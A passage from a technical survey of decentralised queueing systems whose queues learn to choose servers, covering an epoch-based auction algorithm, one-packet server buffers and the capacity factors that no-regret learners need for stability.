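The wait in item 3 is needed because a single failure doesn't show whether the queue has lost the server. A queue that holds a server with a success rate of at least δ fails L times in a row with probability at most (1 − δ)^L. With δ = 0.5 and L = 35, this probability is about 1 in 34 billion, so a queue that has failed 35 times in a row has almost certainly lost the server.

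To prevent ties, each queue shrinks its price steps by a tiny random proportion, less than one part in a billion.

### Two queues and two servers

Suppose queue 1 starts an epoch with 100 packets and succeeds with probability 0.9 at server A and 0.8 at server B. Queue 2 has 60 packets and succeeds with probability 0.8 at A and 0.5 at B. The weights are

| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Queue 1 | 90 | 80 |
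| Queue 2 | 48 | 30 |

MaxWeight assigns A to queue 2 and B to queue 1, even though queue 1 has the larger weight at A. This assignment has a total weight of 80 + 48 = 128, compared with 90 + 30 = 120 for the reverse. Using B instead of A lowers queue 1's weight by only 10, whereas it would lower queue 2's by 18.

The auction reaches the same result. With ε = 0.5, each price step is 1/32 of the weight, so at server A queue 1 raises its bid by 2.8 at a time and queue 2 by 1.5. Both begin at A:

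| | Queue 1's bid at A | Queue 2's bid at A | A serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 1.5 | Queue 1 |
| Queue 2 raises once | 2.8 | 3.0 | Queue 2 |
| Queue 1 raises once | 5.6 | 3.0 | Queue 1 |
| Queue 2 raises twice | 5.6 | 6.0 | Queue 2 |
| Queue 1 raises once | 8.4 | 6.0 | Queue 1 |
| Queue 2 raises twice | 8.4 | 9.0 | Queue 2 |
| Queue 1 raises once | 11.3 | 9.0 | Queue 1 |
| Queue 2 raises twice | 11.3 | 12.0 | Queue 2 |

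After its last loss, queue 1 compares the servers again. Server A now offers 90 − 11.3 = 78.7 and server B offers 80, so queue 1 moves to B, where it has no rival. The contest takes eleven waits of about 35 steps each, or roughly 400 steps.

The final assignment doesn't always match MaxWeight exactly, because the prices move in steps. Freund and colleagues prove that, unless a queue has an extremely unlucky run of failures, it has at least 1 − ε/16 of the largest possible weight, which is about 97 per cent at ε = 0.5.

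### How long an epoch lasts

The proof requires far more time than the 400 steps in the example. For N queues and K servers, Freund and colleagues set

L_check = max{3, (2/ln(1 − δ))², 2 ln ξ/ln(1 − δ)}, where ξ = ε²/(3200K²(ln N + K)),

L_conv = 99K · L_check · (ln N + K)/ε,

L_epoch = (32/ε + 1) · L_conv,

each rounded up. With two queues, two servers and ε = δ = 0.5, the check takes 35 steps, the bidding phase 37,328 steps and the whole epoch 2,426,320.

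The queues may choose badly while they are bidding, so they have to keep their final assignment long enough to make up for the loss. But the longer the epoch, the less accurately the starting backlogs reflect the current ones. To balance the two, the proof has the queues keep the final assignment for about 32/ε times as long as the bidding, which is 64 times here.

Queues can grow very long during such long epochs. All queues start empty, so all their weights are zero in the first epoch, and by the rules above no queue sends anything. A queue with λ = 0.5 would then have about 1.2 million packets at the start of the second epoch. In the earlier example with the strong and weak servers, ε is 0.11 and δ is 0.2, and the formulas give an epoch of 186 million steps. If queue 2, with λ = 0.4, gets the weak server, it gains about 37 million packets before it can bid again. MaxWeight would have switched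 the servers as soon as queue 2 became the longer queue.

### Exploring with bids that nobody can beat

So far the queues have known their own success rates. If a queue has to learn these rates, lost bids make it underestimate them, because it can't tell a lost bid from a failed service.

In the version with forced exploration, each queue chooses to explore at the start of epoch ℓ with probability min(1, K/ℓ^γ), where γ is between 0 and 1. An exploring queue picks a random server and stays there for the whole epoch, bidding slightly more than the number of the epoch's last time step. This is higher than any ordinary bid, because an ordinary bid never exceeds the queue's backlog, and a queue can't have received more packets than there have been steps.

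If two queues explore the same server in the same epoch, the tiny random numbers make one bid slightly higher throughout the epoch, so that queue wins every time and the other gets no packets through.

A queue's first success therefore proves that it holds the server for the entire epoch. Any later failure in that epoch is due to the server, and the queue bases its estimate only on the outcomes after that first success. If it included the first success, every record would begin with a success and the estimate would be slightly too high. A queue with no success in an epoch learns nothing from that epoch.

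Here the servers keep queues apart by following the bids, whereas ADEQUA's tests need a shared seed to do so. But an exploring queue keeps every other queue off its server for an entire epoch, even if another queue has a much longer backlog. With two servers and γ = 0.8, each queue still explores about 5 per cent of the time around the hundredth epoch.

### Bidding on optimistic estimates

A second version has no exploring epochs. Like UCB for a single learner, it adds a bonus to each estimated success rate:

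estimate + √(3 ln(t + K)/n),

where t is the time step and n is the number of outcomes the queue has used for that server. The result may not exceed 1 or fall below δ. A server that the queue has hardly tried looks attractive, so the queue bids more for it. If it wins, it collects outcomes while it holds the server, again counting only those after its first success. In an epoch of 2.4 million steps, one win shrinks the bonus to about 0.004, so the queue hardly needs to test that server again.

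Exploration now also depends on the backlog. A queue with few packets has a low weight for every server, even with optimistic estimates, so it can't take a popular server from a long queue just to learn about that server.

A mistake does more harm when the backlog is long, so the proof can't simply count mistakes. Freund and colleagues use an argument similar to their later one for a single queue. A backlog can change by at most L_epoch packets per epoch, so a queue that is very long when it makes a mistake was also long in the epochs before it. If queue i makes e mistakes in total, the proof spreads the harm from each over the previous 16e/(λᵢε) epochs. This adds at most ελᵢQᵢ/16 to any epoch for that queue, which is less than the reduction that good choices bring when backlogs are long. The remainder grows like e², and e grows only like ln T, so the remainder's average over T steps goes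 to zero.

An earlier version of the paper, *Efficient decentralized multi-agent learning in asymmetric queuing systems* (2022), describes the method as the first based on UCB for queues, even centrally controlled ones. It resolved a question that Krishnasamy and colleagues had left open.

### What the bounds guarantee

Freund and colleagues measure the backlog by Σ λᵢQᵢ, which gives more weight to busy queues. Divided by the total arrival rate, it is the average number of packets that a new packet finds ahead of it. Their bounds on the average of this sum over the first T steps are as follows, without constant factors:

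| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
| Known success rates | K²(ln N + K) · L_check/ε³ |
| Forced exploration | The same, plus K · min(T, T₀)²/(εT) |
| Upper confidence bounds | The same, plus (Σ 1/λᵢ) · (K · L_epoch)² · ln²(T + K)/(ε²T) |

T₀ is the time by which the estimates are reliable and exploration is rare. The added terms are the loss due to learning, and both go to zero as T grows.

The first bound grows roughly as K³, whereas ADEQUA's is exponential in K². In the four-queue system with one crowded server, ADEQUA's bound was about 10³⁰ packets. The auction's bound on the average total backlog there is less than 10¹² if the queues know their success rates, which is still far too high to predict real behaviour. MaxWeight's bound is of order K/ε, and Freund and colleagues leave open whether decentralised queues could match it.

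Upper confidence bounds give a much better guarantee during learning. In the example with ε = δ = 0.5, T₀ is more than 10¹⁹ steps even with the best choice of γ. Before T₀, the bound for forced exploration grows in proportion to T, so it isn't useful. With upper confidence bounds, the guarantee has no such waiting time, but its factor Σ 1/λᵢ is large if some queues rarely receive packets. This version also requires every queue to have some chance of success at every server, because without exploring bids a queue can't distinguish a server that can never serve it from one where it is always outbid.

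### Simulations against ADEQUA and EXP3.P.1

Freund and colleagues used much shorter epochs in their simulations. For two queues, two servers and ε = δ = 0.5, their formulas give a bidding phase of 95 steps and an epoch of 380. Price steps were also eight times as large, so queue 1 in the example above would move to server B after only two waits, or about 70 steps. The proofs don't cover these settings.

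They ran each simulation 15 times. In the four-queue system with one crowded server, both learning versions of the auction ended with a larger average backlog than ADEQUA. In this system, ε is 0.25 and δ is 0.1875, so even the shortened formulas give an epoch of about 25,500 steps. ADEQUA can change the assignment in every step once it has learned the rates.

The auction did better in larger systems. With eight queues (each with λ = 0.4) and eight servers (two with μ = 0.9 and six with μ = 0.4), both versions of the auction settled much faster than ADEQUA and EXP3.P.1. The capacity factor was 1.31, too low for the general guarantee for no-regret queues. With 64 queues and four servers, ADEQUA required too much computation to simulate. The version with upper confidence bounds settled quickly, and the version with forced exploration took longer.

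The auction with upper confidence bounds performed almost as well as one in which the queues knew their success rates from the start. Most of the large remaining gap to MaxWeight therefore came from decentralisation rather than learning.

Another test changed the arrival rates every 10,000 steps. Three queues shared servers with μ = 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The first queue's arrival rate cycled through 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the second's through 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the third's through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. ADEQUA's backlog kept growing, even when all its queues restarted learning at every change. Both versions of the auction remained stable with no signal that the rates had changed, because they don't use arrival rates. When a queue starts receiving more packets, it grows longer and bids more.

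In a system with four queues, one queue succeeded every time at every server, while each of the others had success rates of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 at the four servers. A good assignment gives the first queue the server that works worst for the others. The auction kept this system stable, but ADEQUA and EXP3.P.1 did not. Freund and colleagues admit that the comparison may be unfair to ADEQUA, which assumes that each server works equally well for every queue.

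### Queues that come and go

Forced exploration can fail if new queues keep arriving. In an example by Freund and colleagues, queue 1 has λ = 0.7 and queue 2 has λ = 0.4. Each succeeds with probability 0.9 at its own best server and 0.3 at the other. At the start of every epoch, a new copy of queue 2 replaces the old one and has to learn from scratch. It explores queue 1's best server half the time. Queue 1 then clears at most (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 packets per step and receives 0.7, so its backlog grows by at least 100,000 packets over a million steps.

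With upper confidence bounds, the newcomer has no backlog and can't outbid queue 1. Freund and colleagues prove that this version stays stable with changing queues if a known amount of spare capacity is always available, the number of queues has a known limit, and no arrival rate falls below some positive constant. Queues must also join and leave in a sequence fixed in advance. In simulations over 100,000 steps, they varied the probability that a new copy replaces queue 2 at the start of an epoch. The two versions performed similarly when replacements were rare. As replacements became more frequent, the backlog rose sharply under forced exploration but stayed low under upper confidence bounds.

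"Stable" means less here than it does for a fixed set of queues, because only packets in queues still present count towards the backlog. If a new copy replaces queue 2 in every epoch, each copy starts empty, has zero weight everywhere, never sends a packet and leaves with all its packets unserved, yet the system counts as stable. Freund and colleagues recognise the general problem, describing a system in which queues leave so often that the backlog stays bounded under any policy, although no policy, even a central one, could serve all the packets.

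### Honest bids, a common clock and known limits

The auction moves much of the coordination to the servers, which must read the bids and take the highest. Freund and colleagues suggest cognitive radio as an application, with licence holders as servers that lend out their idle channels. But on an ordinary radio channel two simultaneous messages destroy each other, so the licence holder would have to accept one request before anyone transmits. They also suggest an online platform where customers send jobs to freelancers. A freelancer can choose between requests, but customers may not want to cooperate.

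Selfish queues would be a serious problem, because nobody pays the prices. A queue that always bid a million could keep its favourite server, and if several queues did this, their bids would no longer reflect their backlogs. Under oldest-first selection, a network might be able to check the packets' timestamps, but a server can't check a bid, because the bid depends on the queue's private backlog and estimates. Enormous bids are even a normal part of the version with forced exploration.

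The queues must also agree on when each epoch begins. A clock error of a step or two would probably do less harm than under ADEQUA, because a queue here keeps the same server for thousands of steps, but the proofs don't allow for such errors. Freund and colleagues say that the algorithm breaks down without synchronisation, and they don't know whether their ideas would extend to queues without shared epochs.

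Finally, every queue needs the same lower limits on ε and on the success rates. Very cautious limits are safe but slow. If the queues in the two-server example assumed ε = δ = 0.25 instead of 0.5, the epoch would grow from 2.4 million steps to 25 million. The queues also need an upper limit on the number of queues, which appears in the formulas, but a generous limit has little effect because the formulas use only its logarithm.

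### Later designs for selfish agents

In *Stochastic Network Utility Maximization in Strategic Queueing Systems*, Nguyen, Berry and Modiano (2026) model selfish agents, each of which tries to maximise its own utility while keeping its queues stable and staying within limits that all the agents share. They look for a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour within those limits. Palma Foster and Tardos point out that traffic in this model is divisible. An agent can split it in any proportion, whereas a queue in the standard model must send a whole packet to one server.

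Nguyen and colleagues first give an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium but ignores current queue lengths, which leads to long delays in practice. Their main algorithm, Strategic Drift-plus-Penalty, uses them. If every agent follows it, none can gain more than about ε by deviating, and the expected backlog is at most of order 1/ε³. Halving ε, which here measures distance from equilibrium and not spare capacity, therefore multiplies the backlog bound by eight. Agents have a reason to follow this algorithm, which they lack in the auction. But as Palma Foster and Tardos note, it still prescribes how agents behave, whereas the results for no-regret queues cover any learner with low enough regret.

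*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) relaxes the timing requirements in more general games, where agents learn asynchronously from bandit feedback without periodic restarts. Its applications include congestion games in which each shared resource has its own changing state. The guarantee concerns how much an agent could gain by changing its strategy, and doesn't by itself limit a backlog.

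*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) uses transmitters on a shared channel as an example. Each transmitter sees only its own queue and chooses, for instance, how much power to use. Its backlog depends on its own arrivals and decisions, and the other transmitters affect only its reward. The example therefore omits the main difficulty of shared servers, which is that a rival's choice can send a packet back to its queue.

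## Servers that can hold one packet (2025)

ADEQUA and the auction need little spare capacity, but every queue must follow the prescribed algorithm. In 2025, Abel and colleagues published a model that returns to selfish no-regret learners but gives each server a buffer with room for one packet. A constant capacity factor is then enough even if servers select packets at random, which isn't true without buffers. Packets also need no timestamps. A later version of the paper, with Palma Foster as a fifth author, appeared at a 2026 conference on economics and computation.

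### Accepted instead of served

As before, packets arrive and each queue that holds any sends one to a server of its choice. The rest of the time step changes:

1. A server with a full buffer rejects everything it receives. A server with an empty buffer accepts one packet, chosen at random, and rejects the others. Each queue learns whether the server accepted its packet, and rejected packets stay in their queues.
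2. Each server that holds a packet, including one it has just accepted, tries to serve it and succeeds with probability μⱼ. If it fails, it keeps the packet and tries again in the next step.

The queue's single bit of feedback therefore shows whether a server accepted the packet, not whether it finished serving it. An accepted packet leaves the queue, which never learns how long the service took. An unused server with μ = 0.01 is as likely to accept its first packet as one with μ = 0.9.

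The difference shows only when the queue comes back. In a system with one queue, as Palma Foster and Tardos explain, a server is free t steps after the queue's last attempt there with probability

1 − (1 − μ)ᵗ.

The server held a packet whether or not that attempt succeeded, so the outcome doesn't matter. After ten steps, the server with μ = 0.9 is almost certainly free, while the one with μ = 0.01 is free with probability 0.096. Unlike in the bufferless model, a rejection can also happen because the server is still working on the queue's own earlier packet.

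### How regret spreads the packets

In the earlier example, no number of servers with μ = 1/3 could keep up with a queue with λ = 1/2. With buffers, two such servers are enough. If the queue alternates between them, it returns to each after two steps and finds it free with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so it can pass on about 0.56 packets per step, more than the 0.5 it receives.

No-regret learners have a reason to use more than one server, even though they don't plan such rotations. The table shows three ways a queue that always has packets could use servers A and B. The last column gives the share of steps in which A would have accepted the packet, given the recorded history. Regret uses this share for comparison.

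| The queue's choices | Packets accepted per step | Steps in which A would have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1/3 | 1 |
| A or B at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B in turn | 5/9 | 4/9 |

In the first row, A is empty throughout, so the queue has a regret of 2/3 of a packet per step. This exaggerates what the queue could have gained, because if it had sent everything to A, A would have been as busy as B was, and the queue would again have placed only a third of a packet per step. But the exaggeration is useful, because a learner that tries to keep its regret low can't ignore a free server for long.

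Buffers also keep the queues from all staying at the perfect server in the earlier example with four queues, one perfect server and three weak ones. Without buffers, each queue cleared a quarter of a packet per step at the perfect server and had no regret for staying there. With buffers, an empty weak server would have accepted a packet in every step, so each queue has a regret of 0.75 per step for staying.

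### Capacity that a controller cannot use

The capacity factor is now total service divided by total arrivals, so extra servers always raise it. In the earlier example with a strong and a weak server, ten additional servers with μ = 0.2 made no difference without buffers, but with buffers they raise the factor from 1.11 to 3.33.

Total service must exceed total arrivals under any schedule, but even a central controller can't always use all of it. For example, one queue with λ = 23/24 and two servers with μ = 1/2 have a total service of 1. A controller sees which servers are free and sends a packet to a free one whenever it can. If the queue never runs out of packets, both servers are free at the start of 1/3 of steps, one is free at the start of 1/2, and neither is free at the start of 1/6. The queue therefore sends an average of 5/6 of a packet per step, and its backlog grows by 1/8 per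 step, or 125,000 packets over a million steps.

The capacity is lost when both servers become free together, because the queue can send only one packet and the other server stands idle for at least that step. A controller that can't see the servers does even worse. It does best by alternating between them, which places 3/4 of a packet per step.

The capacity factor therefore compares learners with a limit that a controller may not be able to reach either. When few queues share many servers, some of the extra capacity they need is not due to learning or selfishness.

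### Three times the arrivals is enough

Abel and colleagues prove that the system is stable if three conditions hold:

- every queue's arrival rate is below 1/2
- every queue has low regret with high probability
- the total service rate is more than three times the total arrival rate.

Like the bufferless proof, this proof divides time into long windows, here of T steps. In nearly all windows, arrivals and services stay close to their averages and regrets are low. What happens next depends on how busy the servers are.

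**Every server is busy in more than half of the steps.** Server j then clears at least about ½μⱼT packets, so all the servers together clear at least half of their total capacity. About Σλᵢ T packets arrive, and the total backlog falls by at least about

(½ Σμⱼ − Σλᵢ) T.

**Some server is free in more than half of the steps.** A server is free in a step if its buffer is empty and nobody sends it a packet, so it would have accepted a packet from any queue. A queue that had packets throughout the window could have placed at least T/2 of them by always choosing this server. Because the queue's regret is low, it must have placed nearly that many. It received only about λᵢT new packets, so it shrank by at least about (½ − λᵢ)T.

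For two queues with arrival rates 0.3 and 0.2 and three servers with service rates 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the capacity factor is 1.7/0.5 = 3.4. In a window of 10,000 steps, about 5,000 packets arrive. If all the servers are busy more than half the time, they clear at least 8,500. If one server is free more than half the time, each queue with a long backlog passes on at least 5,000 packets, while the first queue receives only 3,000 and the second only 2,000.

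Because of the buffer, this argument doesn't depend on the free server's speed. Without a buffer, a free server can serve a queue only at rate μ, which may be far less than the queue needs. This kept the busy queue at the crowded server in the earlier example with a million queues. If the weak servers there had buffers, all the traffic in the system would occupy only about 1 per cent of them at a time, so the busy queue could place a packet with almost any of them at the first attempt.

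The selection rule doesn't matter either, because a packet of any age keeps a server busy and there is no competing packet at a free server.

### Why the proof needs three and not two

These two cases alone seem to require only twice the arrivals. The rest of the requirement comes from queues that are empty for part of a window. Steps without a packet don't count towards regret, so a queue that was empty until shortly before the end of the window may have low regret even if it has cleared few of its latest arrivals.

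Abel and colleagues calculate that when some server is free more than half of the time, a queue can end the window longer than it began only if it still holds no more than slightly over λᵢ²T packets. Roughly, such a queue was last empty within the final λᵢT steps, during which about λᵢ × λᵢT packets arrived. Their potential function therefore ignores that many packets in each queue and adds up the rest:

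Φ = Σ max{0, Nᵢ − (λᵢ² + 3δ)T},

where Nᵢ is the length of queue i and δ is a small allowance for regret and chance.

This has a price when all the servers are busy. Some of the packets they clear may be among those that Φ ignores, so the guaranteed fall shrinks to about

(½ Σμⱼ − Σ(λᵢ + λᵢ²)) T.

In the example, the backlog falls by 3,500 packets, but up to 1,300 of these may not count, which leaves at least 2,200. Every λᵢ is below 1/2, so λᵢ² is less than half of λᵢ, and the second sum is less than 1.5 times the total arrivals. Three times the arrivals is therefore always enough.

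When arrival rates are lower, the same formula gives a lower capacity requirement. If all queues have the same arrival rate λ, a capacity factor above 2(1 + λ) is enough. This threshold is 2.2 for λ = 0.1 and 2.02 for λ = 0.01.

In windows with unusual arrivals, unlucky services or high regret, Φ rises by at most nT, or one packet per queue per step. Longer windows make these cases rare enough that Φ still falls on average whenever it exceeds nT. Pemantle and Rosenthal's theorem then gives a bound on the average backlog that doesn't depend on time.

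This last part is simpler than in the bufferless proof, because a count of packets, unlike an age, can change by at most one per queue in each step. The proof therefore doesn't need deferred decisions, which had required queues to ignore their own length.

The limit of 1/2 on arrival rates comes from splitting the cases at half of the steps. A free server then guarantees a queue only half a packet per step, too little for a queue with λ = 0.6.

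### Random choice among many slow servers

Abel and colleagues also show that some systems need a factor of at least 2. Their example has one queue with λ = 1/2 and k servers, each with μ = 1/n. The queue picks a server uniformly at random in every step. All servers are equally likely to be free, so no fixed choice would have done better on the recorded history, and the queue has no regret.

When the queue tries a server, its last attempt there was i steps ago with probability (1/k)(1 − 1/k)^(i−1), and the server is still busy with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁱ. Adding up over all i, the server accepts the packet with probability

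k/(n + k − 1).

This exceeds 1/2 only if k is greater than n − 1. With exactly n − 1 servers, the queue can pass on packets only as fast as they arrive, so its expected backlog grows without limit. The total service rate is then (n − 1)/n, and the capacity factor is 2(n − 1)/n. For n = 3, the factor is 1.33, as in the random row of the table above. It rises to 1.8 for n = 10 and 1.98 for n = 100.

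The loss occurs because a queue choosing at random sometimes returns to a server too soon and leaves others free for a long time. Competition can't be the cause, because there is only one queue. With 99 servers and μ = 0.01, a queue that visited them in turn would place 63 per cent of its packets at the first attempt, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. Regret doesn't include this loss, because it is measured only against fixed choices.

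This left the factor for arrival rates up to 1/2 somewhere between 2 and 3, until Palma Foster and Tardos proved in 2026 that it is exactly 2.

### Simulations with EXP3

In simulations, the queues needed far less spare capacity than either number. All of them ran EXP3 with an exploration rate of 1/√T, where T was the length of the run.

The first test had three queues with equal arrival rates and servers with μ = 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Abel and colleagues varied the arrival rate from 0.02 to 0.4 and ran 200 simulations of 50,000 steps at each value. The backlog grew in proportion to time only when arrivals exceeded about 90 per cent of total service, a capacity factor of 1.11. Each queue could therefore receive about 0.36 packets per step, whereas a capacity factor of 3 guarantees stability only up to 0.133.

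A single system might be unusually easy, so they also drew 200 random systems with five queues and six servers and scaled the arrival rates to different shares of total service capacity. The backlog again started to build up when arrivals were somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent of capacity. These results are averages over systems and runs of limited length, so they don't rule out rare systems that need more capacity.

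Abel and colleagues then compared random systems of the same size with and without buffers. They counted a run of T steps as a failure if any queue ended with more than √T packets, which is about 224 for 50,000 steps. In 300 simulations at each traffic level, systems without buffers needed more capacity to avoid failure.

To see why, they ran one system 1,000 times for 10,000 steps with buffers and 1,000 times without:

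| | Rates | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four queues | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Five servers | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.0 |

Clearing rates (packets cleared per step) were clearly higher with buffers than without, and the results formed two distinct groups. Without buffers, the queues tended to choose the three faster servers and interfered with each other there. Those servers could clear at most 1.6 packets per step, and only if none was ever idle. With buffers, the queues learned to use the two slowest servers as well. The theorem doesn't cover this system because one of the queues has an arrival rate above 1/2.

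With arrival rates of 1/3 and 1/6 and servers with μ = 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9, each queue's probabilities of choosing the three servers also became nearly constant. If constant probabilities also leave no regret, they form a Nash equilibrium, but only in the short-sighted sense that regret measures.

A smaller system has two queues with λ = 1/4 and two servers with μ = 2/3. It has two equilibria in which the queues use separate servers, and one in which both queues choose at random. In a typical run, the queues settled on separate servers. Over 200 runs at each of several lengths T, the distance between the queues' average behaviour and the nearest equilibrium with separate servers shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T. Abel and colleagues found this surprising, because no-regret learners need not approach a Nash equilibrium even in games without carryover.

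## The exact capacity needed when servers hold one packet (2026)

The 2025 analysis of servers with one-packet buffers left the capacity factor between 2 and 3 for arrival rates up to 1/2, and gave no guarantee for busier queues. In October 2026, Palma Foster and Tardos showed that the exact factor, including for busier queues, is 1/(1 − λ_max), where λ_max is the largest arrival rate of any queue. They also worked out how many packets per step a no-regret learner is guaranteed to place when it has the servers to itself.

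### Servers that recharge

Suppose a single queue always has packets to send. As before, the probability that a server is free t steps after the queue last tried it is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵗ. The longer the queue waits before trying a server again, the more likely that server is to accept the packet.

Bandit problems of this kind are called recharging bandits. Immorlica, in *Recharging Bandits*, defined them by an expected payoff that increases with the time since the learner last made that choice and is concave, meaning that each further step of waiting adds less than the one before. Most applications are in recommendation. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder (2019), in *Recovering Bandits*, give the example of a shopper who has just bought a television and has little interest in seeing another until the set nears the end of its life.

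If the queue knew all the service rates, it could plan its visits to the servers in advance, without reacting to acceptances and rejections. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, note that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, even when the learner knows every payoff function, so probably no efficient method solves every case. Their efficient method earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible payoff, on average over a long run. For concave payoffs, a method by Immorlica and Robert Kleinberg comes as close to the optimum as desired.

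A learner such as EXP3 does not plan a schedule. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder expected such algorithms to do badly when payoffs recover, because these algorithms are designed only to match the best constant choice, which is clearly a poor plan in that case. For servers with one-packet buffers, however, the loss is moderate.

### What low regret guarantees

Suppose the queue places rⱼ packets per step at server j and r packets per step in total. An accepted packet is still in the buffer one step later with probability 1 − μⱼ, two steps later with probability (1 − μⱼ)², and so on. On average it blocks the server for (1 − μⱼ)/μⱼ later steps, which is 2.33 steps for μⱼ = 0.3. In every other step, server j would have accepted a packet. On the recorded history, a queue that always chose server j would therefore have placed

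1 − rⱼ(1 − μⱼ)/μⱼ

packets per step. The fraction μⱼ/(1 − μⱼ) is the odds of success, written ρⱼ. If the queue has no regret, it did at least as well as this fixed choice:

r ≥ 1 − rⱼ/ρⱼ, or equivalently rⱼ ≥ ρⱼ(1 − r).

So the queue must place some packets at every server, even a slow one. Adding up these inequalities over all servers gives r ≥ ρ(1 − r), where ρ is the sum of the odds, and hence

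r ≥ ρ/(1 + ρ).

Palma Foster and Tardos obtain the same result by summing the acceptance probabilities over the gaps between visits. The inequalities leave out terms whose share of the total goes to zero as the run gets longer. A queue with no-regret learning is stable at any arrival rate below ρ/(1 + ρ).

Three servers with μ = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 have odds of 1, 0.429 and 0.111, which add up to 1.54. Every no-regret learner therefore places at least 0.606 packets per step, more than the 0.5 that the fastest server could handle alone.

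### Choosing servers in proportion to their odds

The queue achieves exactly this guarantee if it picks server j with probability πⱼ = ρⱼ/ρ in every step, whatever happened before. In the example, these probabilities are 64.9, 27.8 and 7.2 per cent.

If a queue uses server j with a fixed probability πⱼ, the server accepts its packets with probability

ρⱼ/(πⱼ + ρⱼ).

With πⱼ = ρⱼ/ρ, this equals ρ/(1 + ρ) at every server. In the record, every fixed choice then looks equally good and no better than what the queue did, so the queue has no regret. With any other fixed probabilities, some server would accept packets more often than the rest, and the queue would have regret from not using it more. Therefore, if a no-regret learner's probabilities converge, they must converge to these values.

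As in the 2025 example, random choice loses packets because it ignores how long each server has been left alone. To see how much this matters, Palma Foster and Tardos derive an upper limit for any policy, even one that knows all the rates but can't see which servers are free. Because acceptance is concave in the waiting time, evenly spaced visits to a server are best. The limit is highest when every visit has the same chance of success, which gives

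1 − (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) … (1 − μₘ).

For the three servers, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.685. Reaching it would require visiting the servers every 1.67, 3.24 and 10.96 steps, which no real timetable can do, but a queue can get close. If the servers are A, B and C in order of speed, the queue can repeat the ten-step pattern A B A A B A C A B A. It then visits A every one or two steps, B every three or four, and C every ten, and places 0.673 packets per step. At an arrival rate of 0.65 this queue would be stable, whereas one that chose servers in proportion to the odds would grow by about 44,000 packets over a million steps.

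Ordinary regret again helps by overstating what a fixed choice would have achieved. A queue that always used server A would place only 0.5 packets per step, but A is free in 60.6 per cent of the recorded steps, so keeping ordinary regret low pushes the queue to place 0.606. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a general method for achieving low policy regret, which leaves out this overstatement. The method would do harm here because it repeats one choice for a whole batch of steps before evaluating it, and over a long batch a queue places only about μ packets per step at the server it is using.

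### Two equal servers

For two servers with μ = 1/3, the odds are 1/2 each, so ρ = 1 and the guarantee is exactly 0.5 packets per step. Under the odds rule, a queue tosses a fair coin in every step. At λ = 0.5, this queue has no regret but places packets only as fast as they arrive, and its expected backlog grows without limit. At λ = 0.53, the backlog grows by about 30,000 packets over a million steps.

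A queue that alternates between the two servers places 5/9 of a packet per step, as in the earlier table, so it is stable at both arrival rates. It also has no regret. Low regret is therefore compatible with the better plan but doesn't lead a queue to it.

### At least 77 per cent of the best possible

How much can a no-regret learner lose compared with the best timetable? The upper limit for any policy is never more than 1 − e^(−ρ), so both sides of the comparison depend only on the sum of the odds:

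| Sum of the odds, ρ | Learner places at least | Any policy places at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.79 |
| 1.79 | 0.642 | 0.833 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.993 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.95 |

The ratio is lowest, at about 0.77, when ρ is 1.79. Timing matters most when the servers' total speed is intermediate. If their total speed is very low, a queue that always has packets keeps nearly all the servers full, whatever order it visits them in. If it is very high, nearly every attempt succeeds.

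The 0.77 figure is exact, because systems with many equal servers come arbitrarily close to it. With 100 servers that each have μ = 0.0176, random choice places 0.642 packets per step and visiting the servers in turn places 0.830, a ratio of 0.773. In the three-server example, the guarantee is 88 per cent of the upper limit.

The result also covers a greedy queue that always picks the server most likely to be free. This queue has no regret because no other server had a better chance of being free at any step. With equal servers, it visits them in turn, which is optimal. To follow the same rule with unequal servers, it would have to know the service rates or learn how the probability of acceptance depends on the waiting time. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder designed algorithms that learn this kind of relationship and then choose several steps ahead.

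Their warning about ordinary learners is more accurate for other kinds of recharging. Suppose there are 100 options, each of which gives a reward of 1 if the learner has not chosen it in the previous 99 rounds, and 0 otherwise. A learner that takes them in turn soon gets 1 every round. One that chooses at random also has no regret, because all the options look alike in the long run, but it averages only 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, per round. The 77 per cent guarantee depends on the servers recharging gradually, with the largest gains in the first steps.

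### The factor for many queues

With several queues, other queues' packets also fill the buffers, and no queue can tell from its own visits when a server will be free. Palma Foster and Tardos prove that the system is stable if every queue has low regret with high probability and

total arrival rate < (1 − λ_max) × total service rate.

The capacity factor must therefore exceed 1/(1 − λ_max), where λ_max is the largest arrival rate of any queue. This threshold is 1.11 when λ_max is 0.1, 2 when it is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.9. For queues with equal arrival rates of 0.1, the 2025 proof needed a factor of 2.2.

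The improvement brings the theory much closer to the 2025 simulations. With three equal queues, the guaranteed arrival rate per queue rises from 0.133 to 0.286, compared with about 0.36 in the simulations.

As in the earlier result with buffers, the factor compares total service with total arrivals, so it cannot be compared directly with the factor of 2 that Gaitonde and Tardos proved for servers without buffers. For example, if one queue has λ = 0.1 and twelve servers each have μ = 0.01, total service is 1.2 times total arrivals, so a no-regret queue is stable if the servers have buffers. Without buffers, the queue could clear at most 0.01 packets per step under any schedule.

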